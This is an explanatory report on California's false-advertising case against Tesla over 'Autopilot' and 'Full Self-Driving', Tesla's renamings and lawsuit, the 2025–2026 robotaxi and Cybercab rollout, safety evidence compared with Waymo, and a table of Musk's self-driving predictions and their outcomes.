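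Cox wrote that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The word is ambiguous because an aircraft's autopilot also works under a pilot's supervision, which gives it an accurate meaning as well as a misleading one. But she called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

Cox works for the state's Office of Administrative Hearings, though Electrek describes her decision as a court's ruling. The decision was a proposal that the DMV could change, so the agency that brought the case also had the final say. But Cox was outside the department, and the DMV used its power to make the penalty lighter.

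The DMV's case independently points to a theme of Siddiqui's reporting, the gap between what Tesla led people to expect and what its cars could do. His 2023 investigation drew on sources inside Tesla, whereas the DMV relied mainly on material on Tesla's website. The accusations did not cover Musk's predictions with specific dates, which are harder to prove false than a product name. The Los Angeles Times noted that he usually hedged those predictions with words like "expect" and "hope".

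### The penalties

Cox recommended suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. The DMV imposed the suspensions but put them on hold.

| Licence | Judge's recommendation | DMV's decision, December 2025 | Outcome, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 30-day suspension | 30-day suspension, permanently stayed | No suspension |
| Dealer | 30-day suspension | 30-day suspension, stayed for 90 days | No suspension, because Tesla complied |

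California is Tesla's largest US market. Buyers there registered more than 135,000 new Teslas in the first nine months of 2025, so a month without sales could have affected about 15,000 cars. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, said he wanted to give Tesla "one more chance" and called the company "very important to the state" (Mui and Nieves, 2025, *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales*).

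News reports gave the deadline as either 60 or 90 days, and both figures are right. The Deep Dive's *Tesla Can Still Sell In California… For Now* reports that Tesla had 60 days to either confirm that it no longer used "Autopilot" for systems below Level 3 or show that it had improved the systems enough to reach that level. Level 3 is the lowest level at which the car drives itself without constant human monitoring. The DMV then had 15 days to respond, and if it was satisfied, the stay on the dealer suspension would become permanent. The 90-day stay left time for this check before any suspension began.

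These deadlines applied only to "Autopilot". While the case was under way, Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV accepted the change. Tesla therefore kept most of the name that Cox had criticised more severely, adding one word in brackets. The addition is more effective than the old disclaimer because it appears wherever the full name does. But "Full Self-Driving" and "Supervised" are hard to reconcile, since a car that fully drives itself should not need supervision.

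Tesla responded to the December decision by saying that it concerned the name "Autopilot" and that no customer had reported a problem. The remedy did concern that name, but the decision also included a finding on FSD. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports that a spokesperson declined to tell Reuters how Tesla knew that no customers had complained. Even if nobody complained to the DMV, several customers had by then sued Tesla over FSD.

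In January 2026 Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* (2026). KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports instead that Tesla renamed the feature "Traffic Aware Cruise Control". Autopilot had combined cruise control with lane-keeping, so both accounts would be right if Tesla removed lane-keeping and kept cruise control. KFI AM 640 adds that Tesla began consistently using the "(Supervised)" label, which it had introduced more than two years earlier. On February 17 the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had done what it asked.

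Tesla also stopped selling FSD for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, at $99 a month. The DMV had not asked for this. Electrek links the change to the DMV case because it took effect on February 14, the DMV's deadline, and points out that a monthly subscription does not oblige Tesla to promise future autonomy. Avoiding that promise would be a sensible reason for the change, but the only evidence for it is the timing.

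### Tesla's lawsuit

In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla had until February 14 to seek court review, three days before the DMV confirmed its compliance. If it had waited for the department's answer, it might have lost the right to challenge the findings. That deadline is a simpler explanation for the lawsuit than the contradiction Electrek saw in complying with a ruling and then suing over it.

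Tesla has reason to want the findings removed even without a suspension. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered it to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, and an official finding of misleading advertising could help plaintiffs in similar cases. The DMV said it would defend the judge's findings. No ruling has been reported since, so the decision apparently still stands.

In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the customers could not pursue their own lawsuit as a class. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that there was no proof all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling did not address whether the statement was true. The DMV did not need to trace who had read Tesla's claims, because it was disciplining a licence holder for what it had published.

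### A new name in Europe

Tesla gave up the FSD name in Europe that month. It was seeking EU-wide approval for the software and needed governments' support. On October 6, Germany's transport ministry described September talks between its minister, Steffen Bilger, and the company. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that Tesla offered to call the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" to make clear that drivers remain fully responsible. The two sides also agreed to let the software exceed speed limits by up to 10 percent, and Bilger then pushed for prompt approval. FSD was available in eight European countries at the time.

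By October 10 the new name was on Tesla's European websites, according to The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism*. It replaced "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", the wording that had satisfied California eight months earlier.

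## Robotaxi promises and what was delivered, 2024 to 2026

On October 10, 2024, while California's advertising case was still open, Musk presented the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Siddiqui listed the main promises that night: the Cybercab would cost under $30,000 and enter production before 2027, and Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y would drive unsupervised in 2025. The Model 3 and Model Y would do this in Texas and California, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Elon Musk unveils Tesla's 'Cybercab,' plans to bring autonomous driving*.

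Much of the pitch dated from 2019. Musk again described a car in which "you can fall asleep and wake up at your destination". He also repeated his argument that a car would be worth more if it were used more, but raised the multiple from five to as much as ten. This time he warned that he tends "to be a little optimistic with time frames" (Fortune, 2024).

Seth Goldstein, an analyst at Morningstar Research, thought Tesla first had to succeed with unsupervised driving in the cars it already sold. Unlike a Model Y, the Cybercab has no controls that would let a person drive it while the software is unfinished.

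Musk made a narrower promise in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he said Tesla would launch unsupervised FSD in Austin by June and expand to other US cities soon after.

### The explanation in *Hubris Maximus*

Siddiqui's book appeared two months before the Austin deadline. It begins in 2017, when Musk first proposed a pay deal that would grant him stock options as Tesla's market value rose. In *Book of the day*, a review for the New Zealand Listener, Finnemore (2025) reports Siddiqui's argument that the deal encouraged Musk to raise the share price whatever the consequences and to build up his own myth. A Goodreads reader quotes an advance copy in which Siddiqui says Tesla was "effectively handcuffing its future to one man".

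Few people could restrain Musk, which is the other half of the explanation. According to the publisher's description, he replaced those who questioned him with loyalists. Siddiqui also describes pressure on people outside the company, such as Missy Cummings, an engineer whom NHTSA hired as a safety adviser in 2021. He calls her story a "cautionary tale" about officials who mention Tesla or Musk, because Musk's tweets can turn his fans against them.

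Musk had a financial reason to talk about self-driving. A Bloomberg column reprinted by BusinessWorld (2026) put Tesla's share price at 198 times its expected earnings, against about 25 for the other largest technology companies. Profits from selling cars cannot justify such a price, so investors must be paying mostly for something Tesla has yet to build. Musk has told them to value the company this way, saying in a remark quoted by Project Syndicate that the way to think of Tesla was "almost entirely in terms of solving autonomy".

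The pay deal cannot explain why the promises started, because Tesla was already selling FSD in 2016. Musk owned a large part of the company by then and stood to gain from a higher share price anyway. But bold claims did not reliably raise the price. Tesla's shares fell on the day of the 2019 robotaxi promise, and they fell almost 9 percent the day after the Cybercab event. The incentive argument better explains why Musk kept returning to the subject over the years than why he made a claim on any particular date.

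Sincere optimism would explain many of the same predictions. Musk has been just as wrong where no share price was at stake. In 2017, when SpaceX had no publicly traded shares, he aimed to land cargo ships on Mars in 2022. In an interview for Nebraska Public Media's *UNL graduate publishes book about Elon Musk's life and career* (2025), Siddiqui himself grouped Tesla's self-driving technology with SpaceX and the purchase of Twitter as "gigantic bets", and people who make such bets usually believe in them. He said the self-driving technology could be "a major coup for the company" or drag it down.

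Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what Musk privately believed. The former employees in Siddiqui's 2023 article and the 2021 California memo show that people working on the software did not share his expectations, but not that he accepted their view. Even an honest optimist needs colleagues who will correct him, so the lack of restraint on Musk matters under either explanation and is the stronger half of Siddiqui's argument.

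The incentives are more useful for explaining why Tesla's board and shareholders tolerated the missed dates. The shares had done very well. In November 2025, three in four investors backed a new pay deal worth up to $1 trillion in stock, according to Fortune (2025). Its goals include a market value of $8.5 trillion, a million robotaxis and 10 million FSD subscribers (Fortune, 2025), so Musk can no longer earn all of it by raising expectations alone. Tesla's market value must average $2 trillion over six months to meet the first valuation target, which guards against rewarding a brief surge. According to Fortune (2025), new promises could nevertheless raise the share price enough to meet that target.

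Reviewers mostly praised the reporting but had doubts about the book. Publishers Weekly (2025) admired its "meticulous reportage" but found the storytelling weaker than in *Battle for the Bird*, Kurt Wagner's book about Twitter. Kirkus Reviews (2025) called it revealing and a useful companion to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, which it considered better. Finnemore found it hard to fault Siddiqui's diligence, but noticed repetition and wanted more about what reporting on Musk was like. Several Goodreads readers complained that they learned little new. If they are right, the book mainly adds an interpretation to evidence that Siddiqui and others had already published.

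### The Austin service

Tesla opened its Austin service on June 22, 2025, within Musk's deadline. The service carried invited passengers in a small number of Model Ys. Musk had promised unsupervised driving, but a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat to watch the road and intervene. Fortune reported that about 30 robotaxis were on the road by September.

On January 22, 2026, seven months after the launch, Tesla began offering some Austin rides with no monitor in the car. This was a real change, because no version of the FSD beta had ever driven paying passengers with nobody aboard to correct it. Tesla's robotaxis had driven about a million unsupervised miles when the Cybercab entered service in September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Su (2026), in Tencent's Chinese-language *Tesla Speeds Up Its Break With the "Old Story"*,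 reported that the total had reached nearly two million miles by the end of that month, an eightfold increase in one quarter.

Dallas became the second-busiest city for Tesla's robotaxis. They drove 608,130 miles there without a monitor between January 22 and October 18, according to Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, and from November 11 the city's Model Ys ran around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat. ITHome's Chinese-language *200 Added in One Day, Cybercabs Are Over Half of Tesla's Texas Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports both the mileage and the round-the-clock service.

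The service covers much less ground than "Full Self-Driving" suggests. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, counted six US metropolitan areas in October 2026. Most of the zones were small parts of those cities, where the cars kept to low-speed routes and largely avoided highways. Lambert is a persistent critic of Tesla. Waymo also began with restrictions like these, and they are a sensible way to introduce the technology, but Tesla had rejected that approach when Musk promised that an update would make the whole fleet autonomous.

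In October 2026, every Tesla "robotaxi" in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a human driver, while Cybercabs in Austin carried passengers without one. Lambert attributes the use of drivers in the Bay Area to Tesla's reluctance to give the California DMV the data that the state requires from autonomous vehicles. In a state rulemaking, Tesla argued that its Level 2 cars should remain outside the rules for autonomous vehicles. It also opposed a Waymo proposal to stop Level 2 services from using words such as "driverless" and "robotaxi", according to dshr (2026), a personal blog. The two positions are legally consistent.

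### The Cybercab

Potter reports in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* that paid Cybercab rides began in Austin on September 3, 2026. The first Cybercab had come off the production line in Texas in February, about ten months before Musk's production deadline. In October, Tesla was still putting every Cybercab it built into its own fleet.

Texas registrations give the best public measure of that fleet. On November 17 Tesla added 200 Cybercabs, bringing its Texas total to 1,507 vehicles, 773 of them Cybercabs. Waymo had 1,321. Hale (2026) reported in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them. The number in service was at least 518, since riders will not have seen every working car. The registered total may overstate it, because some registered cars may be sitting unused. On November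 19 the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin, although Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had said in October that service in Dallas would start in November.

Tesla opened Cybercab orders to selected customers in mid-November at $29,990, ten dollars below the promised limit. Buyers must also pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit and take a $299 monthly "Autonomy Subscription", with the first month included, according to Klender (2026) in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*. Over five years, the other 59 payments add $17,641, for a total of $47,631 before insurance, charging and repairs. An owner could not sensibly cancel the subscription and drive the car by hand. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* that Musk himself thinks the fee is too high.

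At Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, Musk said the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and more in 2027. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars by remote control, and the company has not finished the software that would let owners do this. This is a practical obstacle to private ownership because the Cybercab has no steering wheel.

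US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, many of which assume that a car has a driver. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the Cybercab. Tesla asked for more time and got a 30-day extension, to October 30, according to Su.

### Customers' cars

The promise that matters most to people who bought FSD is that their own cars will drive unsupervised. On the October 2026 earnings call, Elluswamy gave a target of the second quarter of 2027. Lambert reported that owners would add their cars to the robotaxi fleet that Tesla manages, and that the cars would drive unsupervised only where that fleet operates. This is the "Tesla Network" of 2019, limited to certain areas. An owner in a small town would gain nothing from it at first, and an owner in Dallas would still have to supervise the car on the way to Houston.

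Musk has said that older Teslas with Hardware 3, the computer the company unveiled in April 2019, cannot drive unsupervised. By his own account, the million cars he forecast that day lacked the hardware they needed. Tesla skipped a shareholder question about Hardware 3 upgrades on its October earnings call, although it was among the five most popular submitted, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

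Customers are nevertheless buying the supervised product. Su reports that Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67 percent more than a year earlier, and that over 75 percent of its new cars in North America came with one. These figures show that drivers find FSD useful, or at least worth trying, but not that they trust it to drive unsupervised.

### Evidence on safety

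In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in about 2.9 million Teslas. It had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had run red lights and others had entered the wrong lane. Fifty-eight reports from so many cars cannot establish how often the software fails, and some drivers may have been wrong about whether it was on. But several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which points to a repeatable fault rather than inattentive drivers. Tesla told the agency it had dealt with the problem there. As with the Lombard Street fix in Siddiqui's 2023 article, that is little evidence that the software works elsewhere.

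The software had clearly improved since the videos of 2022. At the end of 2025, an owner named David Moss reported travelling about 2,700 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, without taking over. Musk had promised a coast-to-coast demonstration by the end of 2017. But even software that needed a human once every 1,000 miles, on average, would complete such a trip about 7 percent of the time, so with many owners trying, one would probably succeed. A robotaxi company needs its cars to go far more than 1,000 miles between serious mistakes.

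Tesla's own figures are more favourable. In November 2025 it reported that drivers using FSD went about seven times as far between major crashes as the average US driver. These drivers had newer cars than average and were supervising the software, so the figure has the same basic limitation as the 2019 Autopilot statistics.

Robotaxis without monitors avoid that limitation, so their crash record is the most relevant evidence Tesla has. By mid-January 2026, the company had reported 14 crashes involving the Austin service to NHTSA, but it had asked the agency to withhold the descriptions. Without them, outsiders could not tell from these early reports whether a robotaxi had hit something or been hit by another driver while stationary.

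### Waymo's lead

Tesla now has more registered vehicles than Waymo in Texas, but far less experience. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026 and was giving over half a million rides a week. Tesla's two million miles are less than 1 percent of that distance.

The difference affects what each company can prove. Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles on similar streets. Over two million miles, an equally safe fleet would average six, but about 15 percent of the time it would have three or fewer by luck and look at least twice as safe as it was. Over 270 million miles, the expected number is 810, and luck hardly matters. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Chance can't explain that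 result, though critics can question how the company chose the human drivers for its comparison.

Waymo's cars still make serious mistakes. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued service on city streets. Even with lidar, radar and years of driverless operation, Waymo still had trouble with construction zones, which Tesla had listed among its own software's weaknesses in 2020. The pause temporarily removed one of Waymo's advantages over Tesla, whose robotaxis mostly stay off highways.

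### The predictions and their outcomes

Elluswamy made the last prediction in the table, and Musk made the others.

| Made | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Self-driving software "feature complete" | End of 2019 | Missed; city-street beta reached first customers in October 2020 |
| April 2019 | Over a million cars with self-driving hardware | Mid-2020 | Close on numbers, but Musk later said Hardware 3 was inadequate |
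| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed; about 1,500 registered in Texas in November 2026 |
| October 2020 | Wide release of the FSD beta, "hopefully" | End of 2020 | Missed; released in November 2022 |
| December 2020 | Level 5 driving | End of 2021 | Missed |
| October 2022 | Beta for all North American buyers | About a month | Met |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised Model 3 and Model Y in Texas and California | 2025 | Missed for customers; some Tesla-run Model Ys in Texas since January 2026 |
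| October 2024 | Cybercab in production | Before 2027 | Met |
| October 2024 | Cybercab on sale for under $30,000 | Before 2027 | Partly met; selected customers can order at $29,990 plus a subscription, with first deliveries due in December |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Partly met; opened on time with monitors, and first rides without them came in January 2026 |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, within robotaxi zones | Second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |
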